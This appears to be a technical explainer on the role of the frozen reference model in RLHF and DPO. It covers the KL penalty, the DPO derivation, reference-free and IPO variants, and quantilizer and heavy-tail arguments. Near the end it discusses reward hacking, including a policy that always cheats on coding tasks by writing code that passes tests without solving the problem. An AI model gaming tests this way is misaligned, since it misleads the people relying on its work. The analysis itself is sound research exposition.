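# Whether DPO and RLHF need a frozen reference model

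## What the reference model does in RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Both usually start from a model that already follows instructions fairly well, and both keep a frozen copy of that starting model, called the reference model, throughout training. The reference model only supplies probabilities, which the training objective compares with those of the model being trained.

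Keeping a second full-sized model takes memory and computation, and some developers no longer do it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert reports that the teams behind GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models of 2026, ran their reinforcement learning without a penalty for departing from a reference. But *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, calls the tie to the reference important. People disagree partly because the reference does several things and they often have only one in mind.

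### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, so researchers use its logarithm, called the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

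Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it further on example responses, many of them written by people. Preference training starts from the resulting model, called the SFT checkpoint.

To collect preference data, developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Each comparison yields a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

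The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into numbers. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

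A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take the SFT checkpoint, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the human labels as closely as possible. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted the choices of labelers whose labels were not used in training 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so part of the error reflects disagreement among people. A reward model's output is therefore a proxy reward, an approximation of what people want that is most accurate on responses like those in its training data.

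### KL divergence

Both methods need a way to express how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio for A is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, and for B it is ln(0.1/0.5), about −1.61. Averaging these with the policy's probabilities as weights gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The KL is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

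KL depends on which model's responses the average is taken over. Averaging over the reference's responses instead of the policy's would have given 0.51 nats for the same two distributions. When the average is over the policy's responses, KL grows without limit if the policy produces responses to which the reference gives almost no probability, but it rises fairly little if the policy stops producing responses that the reference still produces. A policy that gave A a probability of 1 and never produced B again would be only 0.69 nats from the reference.

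A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so the training code draws a sample of responses from the policy and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

### The two objectives

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The expected reward is the average score that the reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy. By itself, this term would push the policy towards whatever scores highest. The KL term penalizes distance from the reference, and the coefficient β scales the penalty. In the example above, if A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) raises the expected reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.37β. With β at 0.02, the default of Ouyang and colleagues, the penalty is negligible. With β at 2, it exceeds the gain, and the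 objective is higher if the policy stays closer to the reference.

The standard algorithm for this maximization is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO clips its objective so that an update cannot take the policy far from the *previous* policy. Many small updates can still take the policy far from the SFT checkpoint, however, and only the KL term penalizes that total distance.

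DPO aims at the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning, thanks to an algebraic link between a reward and its best policy. Its loss for one preference pair is

−log σ( β × [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a new quantity in the place of the reward: β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. Rafailov and colleagues treat that quantity as a reward implicit in the policy itself. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference, whatever its probability was to begin with.

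The terms inside the brackets can be put in another order. Let the policy margin be the policy's log-probability of y⁺ minus that of y⁻, and the reference margin the same difference under the reference. The loss is then

−log σ( β × [ policy margin − reference margin ] )

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response in a pair a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, perhaps because the rejected one is shorter. The reference margin is then −10. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the policy margin minus the reference margin is zero and the loss is log 2, as it is for every other pair. If training raises the policy margin to −6, the difference becomes +4 and DPO treats the pair as correctly ordered, although the policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability.

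As in RLHF, a larger β in DPO means a stronger anchor (any term that ties the policy to a reference), because a smaller shift in log-ratio is then enough to fit the label. However, RLHF measures the divergence on fresh samples from the policy, while the DPO loss has no separate KL term and evaluates the log-ratios only on responses in the dataset.

### How the anchor came into use

Frozen reference models were used before chat models existed. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The reward came from hand-written rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized divergence from it. They reasoned that the rules were incomplete, so the model had to retain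 what it had learned from real songs, and they wanted its output to stay varied. For comparison, they trained one model on the rules alone. The original network assigned that model's notes a typical probability of about 0.026, which is what a random choice among the 38 options would give. In an experiment with drug-like molecules, the model could exploit the hand-made reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N", and the team had to add penalties to prevent this.

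In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained against a reward model learned from human choices. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The third reason applied to their style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive in tone, so the KL penalty toward the reference had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments they therefore used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per step to hold the KL near a target.

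A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) no longer gave that third reason. The paper trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and its labelers compared whole summaries for overall quality. The penalty now used the model after supervised fine-tuning as its reference. Its two remaining purposes were to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

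Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token when training InstructGPT, and the only reason they gave was "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. RLHF also made their models worse at some standard language tasks. To counter this, they added a separate term that kept training the policy on ordinary pretraining text.

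Rafailov and colleagues restated the earlier reasons for the constraint when they described RLHF: it keeps the policy near the data on which the reward model is accurate, maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. The first reason does not apply unchanged to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They recommended using the SFT checkpoint that generated the preference pairs as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune one on the preferred responses so that the reference is close to the source of the data.

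### Four jobs

These reasons, together with the algebra of the DPO loss, come to four separate jobs.

The longest-standing reason for using a reference model is to keep the policy where the reward is reliable. How much this matters depends on how wrong the reward is away from its training data and how strongly the policy is optimized against it. With a verifiable reward, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem, the policy has much less to exploit, and Lambert gives this as the reason the KL penalty now plays a smaller role. With a learned reward, fresh human labels on the current policy's outputs also help keep the reward model valid, as Ziegler and colleagues pointed out. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with such labels 71% of the time over one whose reward model saw only the initial model's outputs. Both policies were trained with the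 KL penalty, so the penalty alone had not been enough.

The reference model sets a per-pair offset only in DPO. This offset, the reference margin, records where each pair started and so determines how large a policy margin is enough. With a frozen reference, it is a fixed number for each pair. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, for a given prompt and response, only the policy's probability varies during training. A developer could therefore compute all the offsets in advance and delete the reference model before training began. Whether DPO needs the reference for this job depends on whether zero, a constant, or an offset based on length would work as well.

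A third purpose of the reference model is to preserve the model's earlier abilities and the variety of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times their default, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Scores on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD, still did not fully recover, but mixing in pretraining text did restore them. This is one small model from 2022, but it shows that staying close in KL on the training prompts does not necessarily protect abilities that those prompts do not exercise. The KL penalty may also do little to preserve variety. In the two-response example, permanently dropping one of two equally good answers adds only 0.69 nats of KL.

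The reference model also helps stabilize training. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) discusses the KL penalty as a matter of training stability, arguing that errors in the reward model make the gradient updates inaccurate. This argument overlaps with the one about reliable rewards, but the two jobs are worth distinguishing because a run can diverge for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as too high a learning rate. In that case, PPO's clipping or smaller steps may be the more direct fix.

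A reference model may be necessary for one of these purposes and unnecessary for another. A result on maths problems with verifiable rewards has little bearing on whether a chat model can be trained against a learned reward without a reference. Results from these two settings also don't settle whether DPO needs to subtract the reference log-probabilities in its loss.

### What "needed" means

The reference model is needed for a given purpose if removing it makes the result worse and no change to the rest of the training setup can restore it. That setup includes the learning rate, training length, stopping point, data and other terms in the objective. If changes to these restore the result, the reference is replaceable, even if it was the most convenient option.

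Simply deleting the reference model is not enough to test whether it is needed. If β, the penalty coefficient, is set to zero in RLHF and nothing else changes, the remaining settings are still those chosen with the penalty in place. A worse result may mean only that the learning rate is now too high or the run too long. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 and also at 2, with the best values around 0.01 to 0.02. This shows that the coefficient mattered in their recipe, but not whether a different recipe could have worked without it. A good result after deletion can also mislead if the test covers only a function that the reference model was not serving.

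A standard reference model is a separate set of probabilities, is frozen, and is a copy of the starting checkpoint, and a result may count against only one of these properties. If updating the reference during training improves results, that is evidence against freezing it, but not against having an anchor, because the policy still has one. A policy trained without any anchor term still starts at the SFT checkpoint, so a short run with small steps will leave it close to that checkpoint.

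## Derivation: what changes in the objective when the reference is removed

The RLHF objective has a closed-form solution, and DPO's loss comes from rearranging that solution to express the reward. The algebra shows where the reference model enters and what remains without it.

### From a reward to the best policy

Fix one prompt, and suppose the policy could take any set of probabilities over the possible responses. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL from the reference is then

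π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x), the normalizer, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues take this result from earlier work. The proof is a rearrangement: for any policy π, the objective equals

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

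In this example, the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives a best policy of about (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). C has the highest reward, but B is the most probable because C started at a third of B's probability, and one extra point of reward multiplies C's odds relative to B by only e, about 2.7.

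With a uniform reference, the same rewards would give (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), so the original reference halves the final probability of C. The reference has more effect when β is larger. At β = 10, the best policy is (0.57, 0.31, 0.12), which is close to the original reference. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives C a probability of more than 0.999.

A response with zero probability under the reference would keep zero probability whatever its reward. Language models give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in practice the reference penalizes some responses heavily without ruling any out.

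### From the best policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and log Z is 0.77. Adding them recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. For a language model nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

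P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β log π*(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − β log π*(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) )

DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy and trains it to maximize the probability of the human labels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward is interchangeable with one equal to β times a log-ratio. Two rewards are interchangeable if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they then predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

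In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) extend the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The two methods still share an optimum if the best-fitting rewards are finite, but the researchers show that this condition can easily fail in practice. The equivalence also concerns only the optimum, which a real network trained for a limited time on limited data may never reach.

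### Deleting the reference

If the reference gave every response the same probability, the reference margin would be zero for every pair and the DPO loss would become

−log σ( β × policy margin )

Deleting the reference from the DPO code leaves the same objective as replacing it with a uniform reference.

The corresponding change in the RLHF objective follows from the definition of KL. The KL from a uniform distribution over N responses is log N minus the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π over the policy's own responses. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Since log N is a constant, the objective becomes

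expected reward + β × entropy of the policy

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this without going through a uniform reference. They start from the objective of reward plus entropy, find that the best policy is proportional to exp( r / β ), solve for the reward and let the normalizer cancel as before. They also prove that β log π can represent every family of Bradley–Terry rewards. The reference is therefore not needed to express the preferences, but it changes which policy a given set of preferences leads to.

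Çağatan and Akgün (2025) use the same derivation in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* to give SimPO a theoretical basis. SimPO is a reference-free method that also divides each log-probability by the response's length and subtracts a constant margin. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that neither addition follows from the derivation.

In RLHF, "removing the reference" usually means something more drastic. Setting β to zero deletes the whole KL term, including its entropy part, and the best policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. For the example above, with β = 1 in the first two rows, the three objectives give:

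| Objective | Best policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus KL from the reference | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Reward plus entropy | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| Reward alone | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The policies lower in the table are better if the rewards are right, but worse if C's two points are a reward model error.

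A uniform reference over all strings of tokens is an odd distribution to stay close to, although it looks harmless with only three responses. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. If there is a maximum length, nearly all of them have that length, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by the vocabulary size.

The KL term adjusts the reward of a sampled response by −β log π + β log π_ref, while an entropy bonus adjusts it by −β log π alone. Suppose the policy gives two responses a log-probability of −100 each, the reference gives them −90 and −300, and β is 0.05. The KL term adds 0.5 to the reward of the response that the reference finds more likely and subtracts 10 from the other. The entropy bonus adds 5 to both. Çağatan and Akgün describe the missing β log π_ref as a restoring force that pulls the policy back towards the reference as it drifts. The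 entropy bonus instead increases the reward of any response that has become less probable under the policy.

They also point out that a policy can raise its entropy by writing longer responses, since every extra token adds to −log π. With the KL term, the reference's log-probability also falls with length, which largely offsets this effect. Liu and colleagues' model trained with the reference-free loss wrote answers about twice as long as those from their DPO model.

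The equivalence with an entropy bonus describes the policy that training would reach at the optimum over all responses. A short run from the SFT checkpoint on a fixed set of pairs may end far from that optimum, so the gradient is more useful for understanding what happens during the run.

### How much each pair counts

For one pair, differentiating the margin form of the DPO loss with respect to the model's parameters gives

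gradient of the loss = −β × w × gradient of the policy margin

w = σ( −β × [policy margin − reference margin] )

Each training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the policy margin. The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, scales the pair's contribution to the update. The reference is frozen, so it has no gradient and appears only in w. The direction of a single pair's update is therefore the same with or without a reference. The reference changes how much each pair contributes to the total update relative to the others, which is why *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "data weight adjuster".

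At the first step of DPO, the two margins are equal for every pair, so every weight is σ(0) = 0.5 regardless of β.

Without a reference, the weights differ from the start. At β = 0.1, a pair whose policy margin starts at −50 has a weight of σ(5), or 0.993, while a pair that starts at +50 has a weight of σ(−5), or 0.007. The first weight is almost 150 times the second. Margins this large can arise from length alone. The margin tends to be negative when the preferred response is the longer one, so the reference-free loss initially gives the highest weights to many of the pairs in which people chose the longer answer. Dividing by length, as SimPO does, removes much of this effect.

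The difference persists as training goes on. Suppose both policy margins rise by 20, to −30 and +70. Under DPO, both weights fall to σ(−2), or 0.12, because both margins have moved equally far. Without the reference, the weights are 0.95 and 0.001. The pair that started at −50 would need a margin of +20 to reach a weight of 0.12, a shift of 70 instead of 20. Removing the reference therefore makes a pair's weight depend on its current margin instead of on how far that margin has moved from its starting point.

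We can't tell from the algebra which weighting is better. Pan and colleagues consider the equal weights at the start of DPO wasteful, because earlier work on reweighting training examples found that unequal weights can help. But the weights in the reference-free loss depend heavily on quantities, such as length, that have little to do with how much the model can learn from a pair.

Rafailov and colleagues give some evidence that the weighting matters. They trained with an unweighted version of the loss, in which every pair counted equally throughout training, and found that this could make the language model degenerate. Liu and colleagues cite that finding when they write that eliminating the dependence on the reference can lead to degeneration. But the experiment removed the whole weight, while a reference-free loss still has one, σ(−β × policy margin), which falls as the pair's margin grows.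 The result is evidence against a constant weight and doesn't test the effect of removing only the reference.

A frozen reference enters the loss only through one number per pair, its margin, which can be computed before training. Two reference models that give the same margins on the dataset therefore produce identical training runs, even if they differ elsewhere. Çağatan and Akgün plotted the average reference margin of each batch during DPO training of a model with one billion parameters. The averages stayed in a fairly narrow range, which suggests to them that in offline training the reference may mainly supply a bounded margin. But averages can't establish this, because each pair's weight depends on its own margin, and a batch with one pair at −50 and another at +50 has an average of zero.

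### Pairs that start in the wrong order

A reference margin is negative when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call such pairs pessimistic and argue that DPO's training signal weakens too early on them, a problem they call premature satisfaction.

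In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the policy margin to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response about 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But the policy margin is 2 above the reference margin, so the DPO weight has dropped to σ(−2), or 0.12. Without a reference, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73. When the policy margin reaches zero, above which the policy ranks the pair correctly, the DPO weight is only 0.05.

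Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with about 64,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. They used three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference: pretrained, supervised fine-tuned, and trained with SimPO. The better-trained versions had fewer negative margins, but even the SimPO version had them on about 45% of the pairs. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged.

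They regard the early loss of weight as a failure because the finished model generates text without the reference. Only the policy's probabilities matter then, and they are still in the wrong order for these pairs.

However, this order is sometimes optimal under the RLHF objective. In the three-response example, C has a higher reward than B, but the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.34 and B 0.38. The reference margin for that pair is −1.10 and the optimal policy margin is −0.10. A policy that ranked C above B would score lower on the objective because the larger KL penalty would outweigh the added reward. DPO is designed to make the same trade-off. Whether the weight falls "too early" depends on whether training should order the raw probabilities correctly or improve on the reference while limiting KL divergence.

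Comparing the probabilities of two whole responses is also a doubtful way to measure quality. A good 300-token answer will usually have a lower probability than a mediocre 30-token answer, and a model can write well without giving the longer answer the higher probability.

A low DPO weight slows learning on a pair but does not stop it, because the weight never reaches zero. With enough steps, the policy margin in Yuan and colleagues' example would therefore pass zero and continue to rise.

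### When every label agrees

How far the margin would rise depends on how often people would choose the preferred response. If 80% of labelers prefer it, the loss averaged over their labels is lowest when β times the shift in margin equals ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At β = 0.1, this is a shift of about 14. If 99% prefer it, the best shift is about 46. If all of them do, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite shift minimizes it.

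Azar and colleagues based their criticism of DPO on this last case. When one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, no matter how large β is. The reference margin also no longer affects the endpoint, because subtracting a finite number from an infinite one leaves it infinite.

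People rarely agree so completely, but a dataset can easily look as if they did. Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair, so the observed preference is always 100%. Even if a pair has three labels and the true preference is 80%, all three labels will agree about half the time.

β still matters in a run that stops early. The weight falls to 0.01 after a shift of about 46 at β = 0.1, and only after a shift of about 460 at β = 0.01. A larger β therefore slows the drift sooner, but on this argument it doesn't determine where the drift would end. What keeps the policy near the reference is then partly the decision to stop training, and Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to limit the damage.

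In principle, their argument also applies to RLHF, which fits its reward model to the same labels. They suggest that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. With finite rewards, the KL term can still keep the policy close to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

A loss without a reference has the same problem, because −log σ( β × policy margin ) also has no minimum at any finite margin when the labels all agree. The argument therefore shows only that having a reference in the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the trained policy stays close to it, which is not a reason to delete the reference.

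In reply, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the reference and changes how the objective values a preference. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL term. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% gains as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximizes the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a pair from the dataset, this leads to the loss

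( policy margin − reference margin − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's squared loss gives the policy margin a finite target, which is 5 above the reference margin at β = 0.1 and 50 above it at β = 0.01. If the margin overshoots, the loss pushes it back down, which the DPO loss never does for a pair with one label. With two responses, a uniform reference and a preference that always goes the same way, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's probability for the winner converges to 1 at all three values.

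Azar and colleagues also trained policies with the DPO and IPO losses on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. Over 18,000 steps, DPO converged on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. Each probability in that problem could move freely, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) reports that, in a small test with language models, IPO's accuracy depended less on β than DPO's.

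The reference matters more in IPO than in DPO. Without it, the IPO loss would push every policy margin towards the same value, which is 5 at β = 0.1. If a pair's margin started at +50, training would lower it by 45, making the preferred response less likely relative to the other. Removing the reference from DPO changes a pair's weight but never the direction in which the loss pushes its margin.

IPO's finite target also makes premature satisfaction permanent for some pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference margin is below −1/(2β). At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin starts at −10 ends at −5. Any objective that bounds the shift from the reference will leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference is wrong by more than the bound.

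### Responses outside the dataset

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference between the two log-probabilities in each pair, so lowering both by 20 does not change the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that both methods limit how far the ratio within a pair can move from the reference model's ratio, but not how far the policy's probability for a response can move from the reference model's probability.

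Azar and colleagues give a small example in which this leaves the policy undetermined. The reference gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the dataset compares only A with B. Suppose the loss is lowest when A is three times as probable as B. The policies (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both satisfy this, so they have the same loss, although the second nearly always produces C, which nobody has judged. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.09 and 0.91, respectively.

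The RLHF objective would give the two policies different values, because nearly every sample from the second would be C, and the KL penalty would reflect that C had become almost three times as probable as under the reference. The derivation of DPO starts from an objective with that penalty, but the two methods are equivalent only if the comparisons cover every response the policy might produce. Real datasets cover very few of these responses, and the probability of the rest depends on how the network generalizes. To find out how far a DPO-trained policy has moved from the reference, a developer has to sample responses from it and compute the KL separately.

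## Theory: when staying close to the reference protects against a wrong reward

In the three-response example, the KL penalty cut the expected reward from 2.00 to 1.06. Accepting that reduction makes sense only if the rewards may be wrong and staying near the reference limits the damage. Several theorems give conditions under which staying near the reference does limit it. Their assumptions about the errors differ, and not all of them use KL to measure closeness.

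### The reference as a prior

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying each prior probability by the weight of the new evidence and dividing by a normalizer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the best policy under the RLHF objective is the result of such an update. The reference is the prior, which is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the three-response example, and exp( r / β ) is the weight of the evidence. The short proof uses the same rearrangement as the derivation of the closed-form optimum, and it assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends this proof to the whole sequence of steps an agent takes.

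On this reading, the reference helps define the goal of training. Suppose a developer wants a model that never curses and is otherwise unchanged. The evidence then has weight 0 for responses with a curse and 1 for all others. If only response A contains a curse, the resulting policy is (0, 0.75, 0.25), which keeps B three times as probable as C. The developer could reach this target without training by sampling from the reference and discarding responses that contain curses. Without the prior, the instruction doesn't determine how to divide the probability between B and C.

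If β is zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made text less fluent or less varied. They also cite a method that fits a similar target distribution without reinforcement learning and performs about as well. From this they conclude that RLHF works because it approximates a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

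This argues for some term that keeps probability spread out, but an entropy bonus does that without a reference. The collapse onto one response also requires that response alone to have the highest reward. When a program checks answers, many correct responses tie. If B and C are both correct and A is wrong, every split between B and C earns the maximum reward. The split that keeps their original proportions is 0.92 nats from the reference, while always answering C is 2.30 nats away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, find that reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples tends towards the solutions to the task with the smallest KL. The starting checkpoint can therefore act partly as a prior without any penalty. However, this tendency chooses among answers with equal rewards and would not stop a policy from favouring a wrong answer with a higher reward once it had found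 one.

The Bayesian reading doesn't limit the harm from such an answer either, because errors in the evidence carry over into the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the safety of models trained to predict text, notes that a weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as nearly certain. If rewards differ by at most two points, the update can multiply the odds between two responses by 7.4 at most when β = 1, but by as much as 485 million when β = 0.1. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

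### A limit on every response

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit harm without knowing where the reward is wrong. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function doesn't account for market crashes, the agent may cause one.

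Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as those of human demonstrators. It ranks the actions by the given utility and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For example, if the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000.

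This bound holds for any error in the utility function, as long as harm is never negative. It requires a safe starting distribution, and it weakens over a sequence of choices. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately at q = 0.01 could make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as probable as it was under the starting distribution.

Ziegler and colleagues already wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy where their reward model was valid. People in online discussions of AI safety are therefore only partly right to describe the penalty as quantilization by accident, adopted because developers found that text degenerated without it. The mathematical comparison is also loose. A 1% quantilizer makes no response more than 100 times as likely as its trusted distribution does, which puts it ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from that distribution. A policy at the same distance can exceed that limit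 on some responses.

Suppose the reference produces some harmful kind of response with probability 4 × 10⁻²². A policy could produce it 10% of the time, keep the relative probabilities of all other responses the same, and still have a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the reference. This is possible because KL averages the *logarithm* of the probability ratio over the policy's responses, so the ratio can be enormous on a tenth of them. The 1% quantilizer would raise the probability of the harmful kind of response to at most 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

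The RLHF objective can favour such a policy. If all other responses have equal rewards and β is 0.02, mistakenly rewarding the harmful kind 0.94 points more than the others raises its probability to 10% at the optimum, and a full point more raises it to about two-thirds. A real run would probably never find this policy, because reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of responses that the policy samples, and the harmful kind would not appear. But this protection comes from the run's starting point, so it would remain if the developer removed the penalty.

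### Fluent cheating

A more realistic danger is a strategy that the reference model already uses occasionally. Suppose the reference cheats on one in 1,000 coding tasks, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A policy that always cheats, but otherwise writes as the reference does when it cheats, is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.02, the penalty is only 0.14 points of reward, no matter how long the response is. For gibberish that adds 5 nats per token, the penalty would be 100 points over 1,000 tokens. The penalty can therefore keep the text readable while doing little to stop the model from cheating.

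A related worry in the same discussions is that when training runs in several stages, with each stage's final policy as the next reference, the total distance from the original model can grow even though each stage may look conservative. If every stage reaches its optimum for the same reward, three stages at a given β end at the same policy as one stage at β/3.

Language models seem less prone to bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s. Anchoring to a known-good model may explain this, but so may scale, pretraining on human text and limits on the size of each update. If the anchor is the main reason, dropping it removes a safety property that nobody deliberately added. The quantilizer argument can't show whether it is the main reason, because the argument applies equally to a run kept close to the reference in some other way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes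 that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The penalty can also fail when the policy stays very close to the reference, depending on how rare extreme errors in the reward are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that if the proxy rewards of the reference's responses have a finite average and a heavy tail, policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at any KL from the reference above zero, however small. If true utility has a light tail, any gain in its average over the reference's shrinks to zero as the KL does.

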